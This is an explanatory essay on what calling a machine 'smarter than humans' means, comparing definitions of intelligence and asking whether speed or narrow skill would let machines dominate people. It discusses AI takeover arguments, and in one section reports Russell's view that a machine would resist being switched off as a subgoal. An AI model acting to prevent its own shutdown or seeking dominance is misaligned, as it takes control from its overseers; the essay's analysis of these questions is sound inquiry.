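# What "smarter than humans" means, and whether an advantage in speed or in one skill would let machines dominate people

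## What does it mean to call a machine smarter than people?

Many warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) say that machines will become smarter than people, and that people will then stand to machines roughly as other animals now stand to people. The idea is about as old as the computer. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them at some stage "to take control". *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) traces one premise of the present-day argument to that passage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument at book length in *Superintelligence* (2014), and companies now use the term when they talk about their own products. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Sam Altman, the chief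 executive of OpenAI, sees AI beginning to pass the human level and move toward "superintelligence", which the magazine defined as AI smarter than all humans combined.

Calling a machine "smarter" than people can mean several things. It can mean that the machine does the same work as a person in less time, that it beats everyone at one skill but is useless at everything else, or that it copes better than people do with problems nobody prepared it for. Whether the comparison supports the warning that machines would dominate people depends on which meaning the speaker intends.

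### The argument in three steps

Stripped down, the argument runs:

1. Machines will surpass people in intelligence.
2. Whoever surpasses others in intelligence can overcome them.
3. So machines could overcome people.

The conclusion follows if "intelligence" means the same thing in both premises, but people usually support the two premises with different kinds of evidence. For the second, they compare humans with chimpanzees. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, for example, write in *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), that something about human brains put the fate of the planet in human hands rather than in those of chimpanzees. The usual evidence for the first premise is that machines have beaten people at particular tasks, which may not involve the same ability.

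If "intelligence" means skill at arithmetic, the first premise came true decades ago, since a pocket calculator multiplies long numbers faster and with fewer mistakes than any accountant. But the second premise is then false, because multiplying well doesn't give anyone power over other people. If "intelligence" instead means whatever separates humans from chimpanzees, the second premise has some plausibility, but the calculator is no evidence for the first. The only way to get from the calculator to the conclusion is to use the arithmetical meaning in the first premise and the broad meaning in the second, which is the fallacy of equivocation.

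A long list of skills is easy to mistake for broad ability. People don't assume a calculator has broad ability because it is good at arithmetic, but they may assume it of a system that writes software, passes examinations and plays Go, whether or not anyone has checked.

People also make the same mistake in reverse. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell reports hearing AI researchers argue that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world, so superhuman AI is nothing to worry about. He thinks this hardly merits refutation, and he is right about the logic, because the harmlessness of one narrow skill is no evidence about a broad one. The calculator example shows that a superhuman advantage in any single skill isn't enough to let machines dominate people, but it leaves open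 whether there is a better argument for machine dominance.

### Narrow and general, faster and better

An *agent* is a system that acts, and its *environment* is the situation it acts in and gets information from. *Narrow capability* is skill, at any level, in one task or domain. *General intelligence* is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments that are not fully known in advance. This is close to the definition that the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave in 2007.

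Superiority also comes in different kinds. An agent has a *speed advantage* if it does the same thinking in less time. It has a *quality advantage* if it reaches good decisions that a slower or less able mind would not reach in practice, even with more time. A *collective advantage* comes from many minds or copies working together. Bostrom divides superintelligence into similar forms. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes on his book, illustrates them with a baker, who can be better by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones.

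Breadth is also separate from level. Yudkowsky, in *Superintelligent* (2016), grades performance within a single domain from subhuman, through par-human and two grades of superhuman, up to optimal, where doing better is impossible. He wants the top grade because in some games, such as noughts and crosses, even a perfect machine can only draw against a careful child. A system can be optimal in one domain and subhuman in another.

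The two most quoted definitions in the field are very demanding. I. J. Good, a mathematician and colleague of Turing's, defined an ultraintelligent machine in 1965 as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Bostrom reserves the word "superintelligence" for a mind that thinks far better than humans do in "virtually all domains of interest". Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, cite both definitions, along with Bostrom's remark that bats, calculators and chess programs already beat people in narrow domains. He did not count such cases as superintelligence, however large the margin. Good made a similar distinction. In a passage collected in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, he wrote that machines have the advantage in speed and accuracy for routine calculation, and people have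 the advantage in imagination.

Good's argument depends on the word "all". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity can also design better machines, which Good predicted would lead to an "intelligence explosion". That conclusion does not follow for a machine that surpasses people at most intellectual activities but not at designing machines.

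Neither definition is quite clear about whom the machine has to beat. Good compared it with any one man. Bostrom wrote of "humans", and elsewhere in the book, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote him, he reserved "strong superintelligence" for a level vastly above humanity's combined intellect. A machine could outthink each physicist, general and lawyer and still fall short of what several billion people know and can do together. An argument that machines could overcome people in general therefore has to compare them with humanity combined, and evidence that they surpass individuals is not enough.

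### Outperforming, harming, dominating

"Overcome" in the second premise is as ambiguous as "intelligence" and can refer to at least three outcomes. The mildest is outperforming people at a task. Calculators do this, and so does Stockfish, a chess program that beats any human player. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a claim of this kind at Davos in January 2026 when he said, as Fortune reported, that AI models would replace the work of all software developers within a year. That would be an enormous economic event if it came true, but it would not by itself mean that people had lost control.

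A machine does not have to be smarter than people in every way to do serious harm. Russell holds that social-media algorithms, which learned to get more clicks by manipulating people's preferences, have already had disastrous consequences for democratic systems. Even if he overstates the effect, a program with one narrow skill and a very large audience can do damage. The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reject the standard argument that superintelligence threatens human survival, but they also expect that badly designed or badly used AI could cause very significant damage.

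The third outcome is dominance, the ability to prevail even if people as a whole resist. It is much harder to reach than the other two. An engineered virus might kill millions of people without outperforming anyone at anything, but it would not dominate in this sense if quarantine and vaccines could stop it. Dominance includes the ability to do serious harm, but a machine could have that ability without being able to dominate. Beating people at a series of particular tasks does not show that a machine can do either.

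Some definitions include the third outcome. In *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (*If Anyone Builds It*, 2025), Yudkowsky and Soares use "smarter-than-human AI" for a system that is clearly better overall than the smartest individuals at solving problems and finding out what is true, even if top humans remain better at a few tasks. They reserve "superintelligent AI" for a system that vastly exceeds human intelligence, and they assume that neither individuals nor real-world groups of people could compete with it in any practically important domain. This makes the second premise true almost by definition, so the argument depends on the first premise, that someone will build such a system. Yudkowsky and Soares give reasons for their assumption in their book, but a reader can accept that AI will soon be smarter than people in the first sense without accepting that it will be superintelligent.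 They also think the danger doesn't require superintelligence, because an AI only somewhat smarter than people could cause human extinction, but that claim needs its own evidence.

### Whether a machine would want to

The second premise says that the smarter party *can* overcome the other. Whether it would try is a further premise, and some of the best-known sceptics dispute it. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker (2015) asked why superhumanly intelligent robots would want to depose their masters. Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016) quotes him as saying that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence itself". The editor's introduction to his later essay, *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, quotes an earlier remark in which he attributed despots to natural selection in one species of primate. The Decoder reports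 that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, likewise told a podcast that being intelligent and wanting to dominate are "two different things". In a 2026 interview with ThePrint, he again denied that the human desire for domination comes from intelligence.

Their opponents agree with much of this. Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Pinker concludes that intelligence gives a machine no reason to dominate. Bostrom concludes that a machine's intelligence does not protect people if its goals conflict with theirs. The two sides disagree about whether dangerous aims would arise without anyone putting them in. Russell thinks they would, as subgoals. Being switched off would make a machine fail at almost any objective, so it has a reason to prevent this even if it feels no pride or fear.

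Müller and Cannon also find "intelligence" used in two senses here. The claim that superintelligent AI would escape control relies on general intelligence like the human kind, only more of it. The claim that any goal is possible relies on *instrumental intelligence*, which is skill at reaching whatever goal one has been given. A mind with general intelligence could reflect on a foolish goal and drop it, as people sometimes do. Häggström answers that the instrumental sense works for both claims. His example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. If it considers switching to a better goal, it has to judge the switch by the only standard it has, the number of paperclips, so it will nearly always keep its original goal.

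That reply is somewhat persuasive about goals. It helps less with ability, because Häggström assumes that the machine is superintelligent and so has every cognitive ability that people have. Müller and Cannon raise the harder question of programs that already play chess or Go far better than any person. Such a program knows nothing outside the board, and more skill at the game would not explain how it could come to act anywhere else, let alone threaten everyone.

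The question from here on is whether a machine could dominate people. This matters even if Pinker and LeCun are right about motive, because people living alongside such a machine would depend entirely on it not wanting to dominate them and on nobody giving it a reason to.

### Does the argument need a definition?

Some critics of Bostrom's book complain that it leaves "intelligence" undefined and that a better definition would have settled several of its arguments. The complaint has considerable merit. Engineers state a lathe's precision as a tolerance, so they can say exactly what it means for a machine to cut more finely than any hand, and they can find out where the improvement stops. Intelligence has no agreed unit. A writer can therefore base one step of an argument on speed of calculation and the next on social cunning, and the reader can't tell that the subject has changed. Some mental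 abilities may also trade off against each other, in which case no machine could lead in all of them at once, but nobody can examine that possibility properly without a definition. The French AI safety centre CeSIA makes the practical version of the complaint in its textbook chapter *Intelligence*, arguing that people cannot measure something they cannot define, and so cannot track it as a risk.

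Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the lack of a precise definition of intelligence "doesn't mean that it can't hurt us", just as a forest fire can burn a person whether or not anyone understands the chemistry. They treat "intelligence" as a label for something observed but poorly understood, and point out that over thirty years humans won seventy-seven Nobel Prizes in Chemistry and chimpanzees won none. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* gives their working definition, though they don't think their warning depends on it. It defines intelligence as the ability to predict what will happen and to steer events toward some outcome.

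Definitions don't affect what a machine can do, and a vague word is no reason to feel safe. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, claims that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. Stuart Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, so by Kelly's reasoning people are not smarter than chimpanzees, but that has not helped the chimpanzees.

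The forest fire analogy is weaker than it looks. People know that fire burns without knowing any chemistry because fire has burned them before. Nobody has yet seen a machine overcome humanity. The expectation that one could is an inference from other cases, such as humans and chimpanzees, and it depends on the claim that the machine has more of the *same* thing. Someone who wants to know whether an unfamiliar material will burn does need some chemistry, or at least a test. The critics are therefore right on the narrower point that anyone arguing that a machine will kill people has to keep their terms fixed, even though a machine could kill people without anyone having defined those terms.

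A popular solution is to avoid the word "intelligence". CeSIA quotes the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna's 2023 advice to talk about capabilities instead. Its chapter follows this advice, describing a system by how well it performs and on what share of cognitive tasks. The chapter gives the example of a chess engine, which it says outperforms every human on roughly 0.01% of them. This number is only an illustration, because nobody has counted the tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that anyone could count them without making arbitrary choices, since there is no neutral way to divide up all possible goals and environments or to weight them.

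For many purposes, it hardly matters how intelligent a machine is. Someone who worries that a system could break into a power grid can test that directly. Whether a machine could dominate people is harder to test, because people who resist it will do things that the tests didn't include. Its test results are only indirect evidence of how it would cope with those things.

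## How is intelligence defined as solving problems under uncertainty?

In 1991 James Albus, an American robotics engineer, defined intelligence as the ability of a system "to act appropriately in an uncertain environment". He called an action appropriate if it raises the probability of success, and success means reaching subgoals that support the system's ultimate goal. The definition excludes a calculator, because its task involves no uncertainty. It includes a doctor treating a patient with a puzzling fever, or a general who doesn't know where the enemy is. Both have to choose before they know enough, so they can fail even if they choose well.

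Taken alone, Albus's definition is too broad, because a thermostat also acts appropriately in uncertain weather. But Legg and Hutter (2007) note in *Universal Intelligence* that Albus, later in his paper, also required success in a "large variety of circumstances", which excludes a thermostat.

### What some seventy definitions share

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists Albus's definition with about 70 others from dictionaries, professional bodies, psychologists and AI researchers. One psychologist called intelligence the capacity to profit by experience, another called it the ability to carry on abstract thinking, and a third said it is whatever intelligence tests measure. Legg and Hutter found three recurring features in these varied definitions: intelligence belongs to an agent that interacts with an environment, it has to do with how well the agent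 succeeds at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent can adapt to different goals and environments. They combined these features into their own definition of intelligence, achieving goals in a wide range of environments.

The third feature implies uncertainty. If an agent knew everything about its environment beforehand, it could follow a fixed list of instructions and would never have to learn or adapt. Legg and Hutter therefore argue that the dozens of experts who include learning and adaptation in their definitions are assuming that the environment can contain situations the agent could not have anticipated.

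Legg and Hutter leave reasoning, planning and abstract thought out of their combined definition. They treat intelligence as the effect of such capacities, and allow that other capacities, including some that humans lack, could have the same effect. A machine would therefore not have to think like a person to be more intelligent than one.

The overlap between definitions shows that when experts talk about intelligence in general, most of them mean something that skill at one fixed task is not enough to demonstrate. It doesn't prove that this definition is correct, and Legg and Hutter don't claim it does. They say it is hard to argue that any definition is objectively the right one.

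### Universal intelligence, term by term

Legg and Hutter then expressed the definition mathematically. In their model, an agent and an environment take turns. On each turn, the environment supplies an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. Anything can earn reward, such as winning a game or solving a puzzle.

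They illustrate this with a coin game. A player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, and no heads and two heads each come up a quarter of the time, so the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are heavily biased, a different guess may be better. The player can discover the bias only by watching how the coins land, and can then change the guess accordingly.

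An agent's *universal intelligence* is its performance across all such environments, added up:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here $\pi$ (pi) is the agent, $\mu$ (mu) is one environment, and $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so $V$ works like a score between 0 and 1. $E$ is the set of all such environments that a computer could simulate. This set is infinite, so the scores can't all count equally, and the term $2^{-K(\mu)}$ sets the weight of each.

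$K(\mu)$ is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a long irregular string has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can produce it. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

The halving is based on Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next. Legg and Hutter give a fourth-degree polynomial that fits the same four numbers but continues with 58. An intelligent person bets on the simpler rule, and giving simple environments more weight ensures that agents who bet this way do better on average.

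Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Legg and Hutter offer the formula as a definition rather than a test, but they suggest a test could approximate the score by running an agent through a large sample of simulated environments and weighting the results by complexity.

### A chess specialist and a clumsy beginner

Suppose there are only three environments. In the lever game, the agent earns a reward for pulling the left lever. In the alternation game, it earns a reward whenever it does something different from what it did last time. The third environment is chess. Suppose their complexities are 2, 3 and 10 bits, respectively. These numbers are invented to illustrate how the sum works, and real chess would need far more than 10 bits.

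One agent is a specialist that plays perfect chess but does nothing useful anywhere else. The other is a beginner that learns slowly, gets half marks in both simple games and loses every game of chess.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's mark | Beginner's mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lever game | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Alternation game | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Chess | 10 bits | 1/1024 | 1 | 0 |
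| Weighted total | | | about 0.001 | 0.1875 |

The beginner's total is 192 times the specialist's. More chess training would not raise the specialist's total, because it already has a perfect chess score and chess can add at most 1/1024.

Legg and Hutter reach the same conclusion about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It scores very high on chess, but chess has little weight in their measure, and Deep Blue can do nothing else. They rank it below a very basic learning program that keeps a table of its observations, actions and rewards, and usually repeats whichever action has brought the most reward. That program would be hopeless at chess, but it can learn simple regularities in almost any setting, which Deep Blue can't. They add that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless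 until engineers reworked it.

This explains well why people hesitate to call a chess computer intelligent, but the formula may not measure what matters when people worry about machines. Short programs contribute by far the most to the total, and politics, trade and war are not short programs. An agent could fail at everything people fight over and still keep almost all of its score. Legg and Hutter also don't know where a human would come on their scale. Much of the brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses, and they wonder whether some learning algorithms might be not far behind people, or even ahead. A machine could then be smarter than people by this measure without being able to do practical work such as running a shop.

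### When the intelligent choice loses

Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" The questioner hands over the note if the player answers "Yes" and keeps it if the player answers "No". After a few rounds, any sensible player works this out and says "Yes" every time. But the questioner has decided to shoot the player if the answer in the thirteenth round is "Yes". A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say "No" then and survive.

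Legg and Hutter still call "Yes" the intelligent answer, because it was the best choice given what the player knew. The formula also favors "Yes" on average, because it gives more weight to games that are simpler to describe. A questioner who always pays for "Yes" is simpler to describe than one who pays for it in every round except the thirteenth, when "Yes" gets the player shot. Suppose the exception adds 10 bits to the program, so that the deadly game has 1/1024 of the weight of the harmless one, and count all twenty notes together as a reward of 1. A player who always says "Yes" gets 1 in the harmless game and 0.6 in the deadly one, where the money stops after twelve notes. A player who says "No" only in round thirteen gets 0.95 in both. Always saying "Yes" has the higher weighted total because the harmless game counts for so much more.

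That does not help a player who happens to be in the deadly game. Intelligence in this sense means choosing well on the available evidence, and when that evidence is misleading, a better reasoner can do worse than a poor one. A single win or loss is therefore weak evidence about which side was more intelligent.

### Adapting with too little knowledge

Pei Wang, an AI researcher, defines intelligence as the ability of an information-processing system to "adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources". The system's knowledge is insufficient when the future may differ from anything it has met, and its resources are insufficient when it can't consider everything relevant to a decision before it has to decide.

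Chen (2026) explains in *On the universal definition of intelligence* that Wang's definition is about effort more than outcome. An intelligent system makes the fullest use of what it has, which does not guarantee success. The player who says "Yes" in the thirteenth round is adapting in Wang's sense, even though the answer kills him. For Wang, a system can also adapt by changing its environment to suit its aims, as well as by changing itself. Chen cites a 2018 survey by Dagmar Monett and Colin Lewis in which 56% of respondents, who included AI researchers and engineers, agreed or strongly agreed with Wang's definition, the most widely endorsed of the nine in the survey.

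Wang would disagree with Legg and Hutter about a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined. It only looks up answers in an enormous table that has one ready for every situation. Legg and Hutter don't mind how a machine gets its results. If the table covered a huge range of environments, the machine would score highly and they would call it intelligent. Under Wang's definition it would not be intelligent, because somebody has already given it all the knowledge it will ever need, so it has nothing left to adapt to.

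François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, is even less willing to accept performance as evidence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), he defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over some range of tasks, given its priors, its experience and the *generalisation difficulty* of the tasks. Priors are what the system has built in from the start, and experience is the practice it gets. Generalisation difficulty is roughly how far the situations the system has to handle go beyond those it has practised. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get similar practice at tasks that neither knew about in advance, the one that ends up with more skill is more intelligent.

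Chollet distinguishes a system that learns from what it produces by learning. An "intelligent system" uses training situations and feedback to produce a "skill program", which then handles new situations on its own. For example, a neural network together with its training method is an intelligent system, and the finished network that plays one game is a skill program. Testing only the skill program shows how good it is at the game, but not how much built-in knowledge or practice the skill required. Chollet argues that with enough of either, engineers can produce as much skill as they like.

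This explains why skill at chess suggests broader intelligence in a person but misleads people about a machine. Nobody is born knowing chess, so someone who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn, which would also have worked for many other things. A chess program may have reached the same level by a method that works for nothing else. Chollet thinks critics of AI have a point when they dismiss each achievement as "not thinking" once a computer manages it, despite their reputation for moving the goalposts, because the intelligence a chess program displays belongs largely to the researchers who wrote it.

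Generalisation difficulty reflects uncertainty about whether old solutions will work in new situations. When a task's generalisation difficulty is zero, whatever worked during practice works in every later situation too, so a system can memorise solutions and repeat them. Noughts and crosses is like this for a program that has already stored the best reply to every position. The program will never lose, but because it never has to deal with anything new, its perfect play is no evidence of intelligence in Chollet's sense, however quickly or often it repeats it. To test for the ability he has in mind, Chollet built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles meant to require new reasoning and very little acquired knowledge.

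Chollet's definition suits his purpose, which is to guide research toward flexible machines, but it is less useful for judging danger. A system that needed a million times more practice than a person to learn how to break into computers would rate low on intelligence under this definition, yet it could still break into them. A very efficient learner that has not yet learned anything may be harmless for the moment. Learning efficiency becomes important when people change their behaviour. If they invent a defence that the machine never practised against, its stored skill may no longer work, and it then matters how much new practice the machine needs.

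### Whether speed belongs in the definition

Time is one of the resources that can run short, so under Wang's definition an intelligent system has to act before it has finished thinking. Other definitions on Legg and Hutter's list mention time explicitly. The inventor Ray Kurzweil defined intelligence as the ability to make the best use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals. Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, who worked on AI systems that draw on large stores of human knowledge, defined it as the power to "rapidly find an adequate solution" in what seems beforehand to be an immense space of possibilities.

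Legg and Hutter think that resource limits in a definition are "either superfluous, or wrong". If limited computation is unavoidable, every agent faces it and the definition needn't mention it, but if it is avoidable, mentioning it is a mistake. If somebody discovered a vastly more powerful way of computing, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent just because they no longer had to economise on computation. People also don't normally judge intelligence relative to the resources behind it. Legg and Hutter say that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than the human because its brain was smaller.

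The imagined rat is a good argument against dividing intelligence by brain size, but it has little bearing on time because it is no slower than the human. If the rat needed a year to answer each question, many people would hesitate to call it the human's equal.

The word "superfluous" is also a problem, because a definition can safely leave out time limits only if slow agents get lower scores anyway, and in Legg and Hutter's formal version they don't have to. Agent and environment take turns, and nothing changes in the environment until the agent has acted. An agent that spent a century on each move would therefore get the same score as one that made the same moves in a second. The highest score goes to AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter devised. At every step it considers every possible environment and every possible future, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer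 can run it, so it would never make its first move. Legg and Hutter concede that even if one could compute the complexities, the rest of the calculation would be practically infeasible.

They could repair this without mentioning time in the definition by dividing time into very short turns and counting a machine that is still calculating as having chosen to do nothing. A slow thinker would then lose reward in any environment that keeps moving, such as a road with other cars, but not in one that stays still. With that change, the criticism that mentioning time is superfluous seems right.

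Part of the disagreement arises because "fast" can mean learning from few examples or taking little time per thought. Legg and Hutter care about learning from few examples. They argue that dealing with a hard problem immediately depends mostly on experience, and that dealing with it in the very long run may only require trying a vast number of solutions. So they look for intelligence in how quickly an agent learns from the data it gets. Chollet also takes into account how much experience a system needs. A faster processor shortens the time between trials without changing how many the system needs.

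"Rapidly" in Lenat and Feigenbaum's definition of intelligence can mean either after trying few possibilities or in little time. The first meaning describes good judgement. A powerful enough computer can satisfy the second by trying everything, and Legg and Hutter remark that this kind of brute-force search largely works for chess. Bostrom treats speed as one form of superintelligence, so he accepts the second meaning. People who say that machines are smarter because their circuits are faster accept it too, usually without arguing for it.

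### Who chooses the weights?

The length of a program depends on its language, so Legg and Hutter have to fix a *reference machine*, an idealised computer whose language sets the complexity of every environment. Changing the machine changes each complexity by no more than a fixed number of bits, but they admit that this can still change which of two agents ranks higher.

In the three-environment example, suppose the new reference machine has a built-in command for chess, so chess takes 2 bits to describe. The lever game now takes 10 bits, and the alternation game still takes 3. The specialist's score rises from about 0.001 to 0.25, and the beginner's falls from 0.1875 to about 0.063. By this measure, the specialist is now more intelligent than the beginner, although neither agent has changed.

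Legg and Hutter expected such effects to be minor for highly intelligent agents, provided that the reference machine was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that without this condition, for any policy a computer can follow, some reference machine gives it a score as close to the maximum as one likes. Even a policy of doing nothing can be rated as almost the most intelligent. They also proved that AIXI can get nearly the lowest possible score if it plans with one reference machine and is scored with another.

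Several of these results use an environment that copies the ordinary ones exactly for as long as the agent follows a chosen policy. At the first departure, the reward drops to zero permanently. Leike and Hutter call that state "hell", and the weighting that favours such an environment a "dogmatic prior". An agent that starts with this weighting never tries anything else, so it never learns that departing from the policy would not have led to hell. An intelligence test that uses the same weighting gives the chosen policy a very high score, because every other policy ends in hell.

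Leike and Hutter conclude that the intelligence score is "entirely subjective". One can object that nobody would sincerely pick the reference machines in their proofs, which they themselves call unnatural, but they know of no accepted way to say which machines are natural. Requiring the reference machine to be easy to describe on some other machine doesn't solve this, because somebody has to choose the other machine.

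The result rules out a neutral ranking of all possible agents, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel also doubted on more informal grounds. Some rankings can still be better than others. Chollet assigns each task a value that reflects the evaluator's interests, so someone measuring human-like intelligence gives weight to tasks that matter to humans. Someone who fears that people could lose control can give weight to persuasion, business, computer security and war. Because these weights are explicit, critics and defenders can argue about whether they suit the ranking's purpose.

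### Predicting, and profiting from it

In a paper published in January 2026, Chen, of the University of Tokyo, tries to find one definition of intelligence that would allow a fair comparison between humans and machines. Chen judges six families of definitions by four criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap: closeness to what people ordinarily mean by "intelligence", exactness, usefulness to science, and simplicity.

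Chen argues that defining intelligence by success across environments does poorly on the first criterion. Tardigrades survive freezing and crushing pressure, and some viruses infect many species, but few people would call either intelligent. The definition is also hard to test, because nobody can list every environment and any selection may misrepresent the real ones.

Chen instead proposes the *Extended Predictive Hypothesis*, which defines intelligence as "the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction". Intelligence in this sense has three parts. Spontaneous prediction is working out consequences without an outside prompt, as in planning. Reactive prediction is a quick response to events, as when a person gets out of the way of a truck. "Gainability" is the ability to think of possible actions, judge how good their results would be, and so benefit from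 a prediction. In one of Chen's examples, two people expect a good olive harvest. One uses less oil until the price falls, and the other reserves olive presses cheaply and rents them out at the height of the season. The second person benefits much more from an equally accurate prediction.

The benefit has to come from the prediction, so luck doesn't count. The dim player who survives the banknote game benefits without predicting anything. In this respect the proposal improves on definitions based only on results. It is otherwise close to Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of intelligence as prediction and steering.

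Chen also claims that today's commercial AI agents aren't intelligent, because they don't predict spontaneously or grasp what benefits them. This claim deserves less weight than the definition, because it comes from analyzing how such systems work rather than testing them, and Chen says that nobody can yet measure their intelligence by the new standard. Chen recommends that future tests use simulated worlds in which people and machines get the same information. A laundry robot, for example, would have to predict when to hang out the washing, and the examiner would check how wet the clothes were at the end. Somebody would still have to decide which worlds to simulate, which is a more practical form of the problem of weights.

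### A better average can lose the contest

By Legg and Hutter's original weights, the clumsy beginner in the table is 192 times as intelligent as the specialist, yet it loses to the specialist at chess every time. This is possible because the measure is a total over many environments. An observer can use that total to choose the better agent when the environment is unknown, but when the two agents are playing chess, only their chess scores matter.

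*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that even Hutter's ideal agent, which is at the top of the intelligence scale, does worse on Earth than some other agents, because they start with a good deal of knowledge about Earth. Hutter's agent would be unsafe as a driver, since it would have to learn about roads from nothing, but it would do better than Google's self-driving system in environments unrelated to driving.

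Leike and Hutter proved more generally that any agent, however intelligent, that does better than a rival in one environment does worse than that rival in another. To construct the second environment, they give both agents the same history until they choose differently, then reward the rival's choice forever and never reward the agent's. Greater general intelligence therefore doesn't logically guarantee victory in every environment. But the environments in the proof are artificial, and the theorem gives no reason to expect the real world to favour people.

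A struggle between people and a machine would take place in one environment, with particular weapons, institutions and electricity supplies, and might happen only once. People would start out knowing a great deal about that environment and physically controlling most of it. A machine that performs better on average could make up for this if it learned the relevant parts quickly enough or could choose when and where the contest took place. Whether it could do either depends on facts about the machine and its situation that a score for general intelligence does not measure.

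## Is a faster mind a smarter mind?

Speed is the easiest advantage to give a machine, because engineers can run the same program on a faster computer. A machine that thought fast enough might learn to get past people's defences before people could change them. People disagree about whether the extra speed would make it smarter or only quicker.

### Bostrom's three forms

*Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes Bostrom's definitions of three forms of superintelligence, which roughly match the speed, collective and quality advantages already described. A *speed superintelligence* "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A *collective superintelligence* is made up of many smaller intellects, and its overall performance across many very general domains "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". A *quality superintelligence* is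 at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter".

The last definition explains little, because "qualitatively smarter" needs defining as much as "smarter" does. Bostrom explains the term by analogy. As *Superintelligence 5* summarises him, a quality superintelligence would differ from people roughly as people differ from other animals, or from people who lack some particular mental ability. It could do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, even if it were no better at the work they can do. An AI could be superintelligent in this sense without fast hardware, even if its makers limited it to human speed.

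Bostrom thinks each form could eventually produce the others. He distinguishes a system's *direct reach*, the tasks it can do itself, from its *indirect reach*, the tasks it could do by first building something better. The three forms differ in direct reach, but he thinks their indirect reach is the same. A human-level mind running a million times faster than a person could do a century of work on designing a higher-quality mind in 53 minutes. But this only works if the fast mind is good enough to design the better one.

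### Neurons and processors

Bostrom's case for machine speed starts with hardware. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second. A two-gigahertz processor ticks two billion times a second, which is ten million times as often. Nerve signals travel at no more than about 120 metres a second, and light, which can carry signals between chips, is about 2.5 million times faster. Anders Sandberg (2018), who studies the long-term future of technology, notes that computing has already reached the fundamental limit on communication speed, so the advantage in signal speed can't grow much further.

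These ratios compare single components, and a brain uses a great many components at once, so they don't mean that a chip thinks ten million times faster than a brain. Someone who recognises a face in half a second has time for at most 100 neural firings in a row, so the brain must do most of the work in parallel. It has about 100 trillion connections between neurons. If each connection carried one signal a second, the brain would handle 50,000 signals in every clock cycle of the two-gigahertz processor.

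AI chips work in parallel too. A fast one does around a quadrillion simple operations a second, ten times the brain's total by this count. But nobody knows how many operations it would take to reproduce what one brain connection does, so the brain could be doing either more or less computation than the chip.

Experts have disagreed widely about how far computers lagged behind the brain in processing power. Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) describes a 1992 workshop on thinking machines where some participants put the largest computers within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Others suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, which could leave computers short by a factor of ten billion. The majority expected computers to catch up in ten to forty years. All these estimates put computers behind, even though processors of the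 time already ticked at least a hundred thousand times as often as neurons fire. Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) also compares brains and computers by total processing power, and treats software as a separate problem.

Timing a whole task is more informative. *From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin, Legg, Hutter and colleagues, notes that current language models can take in several books in seconds. If a person needs six hours to read a book and a model needs one second, the model is about 20,000 times faster. That is a huge advantage, but far less than ten million, and the ratio would be different for another task.

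### Vinge's fast dog

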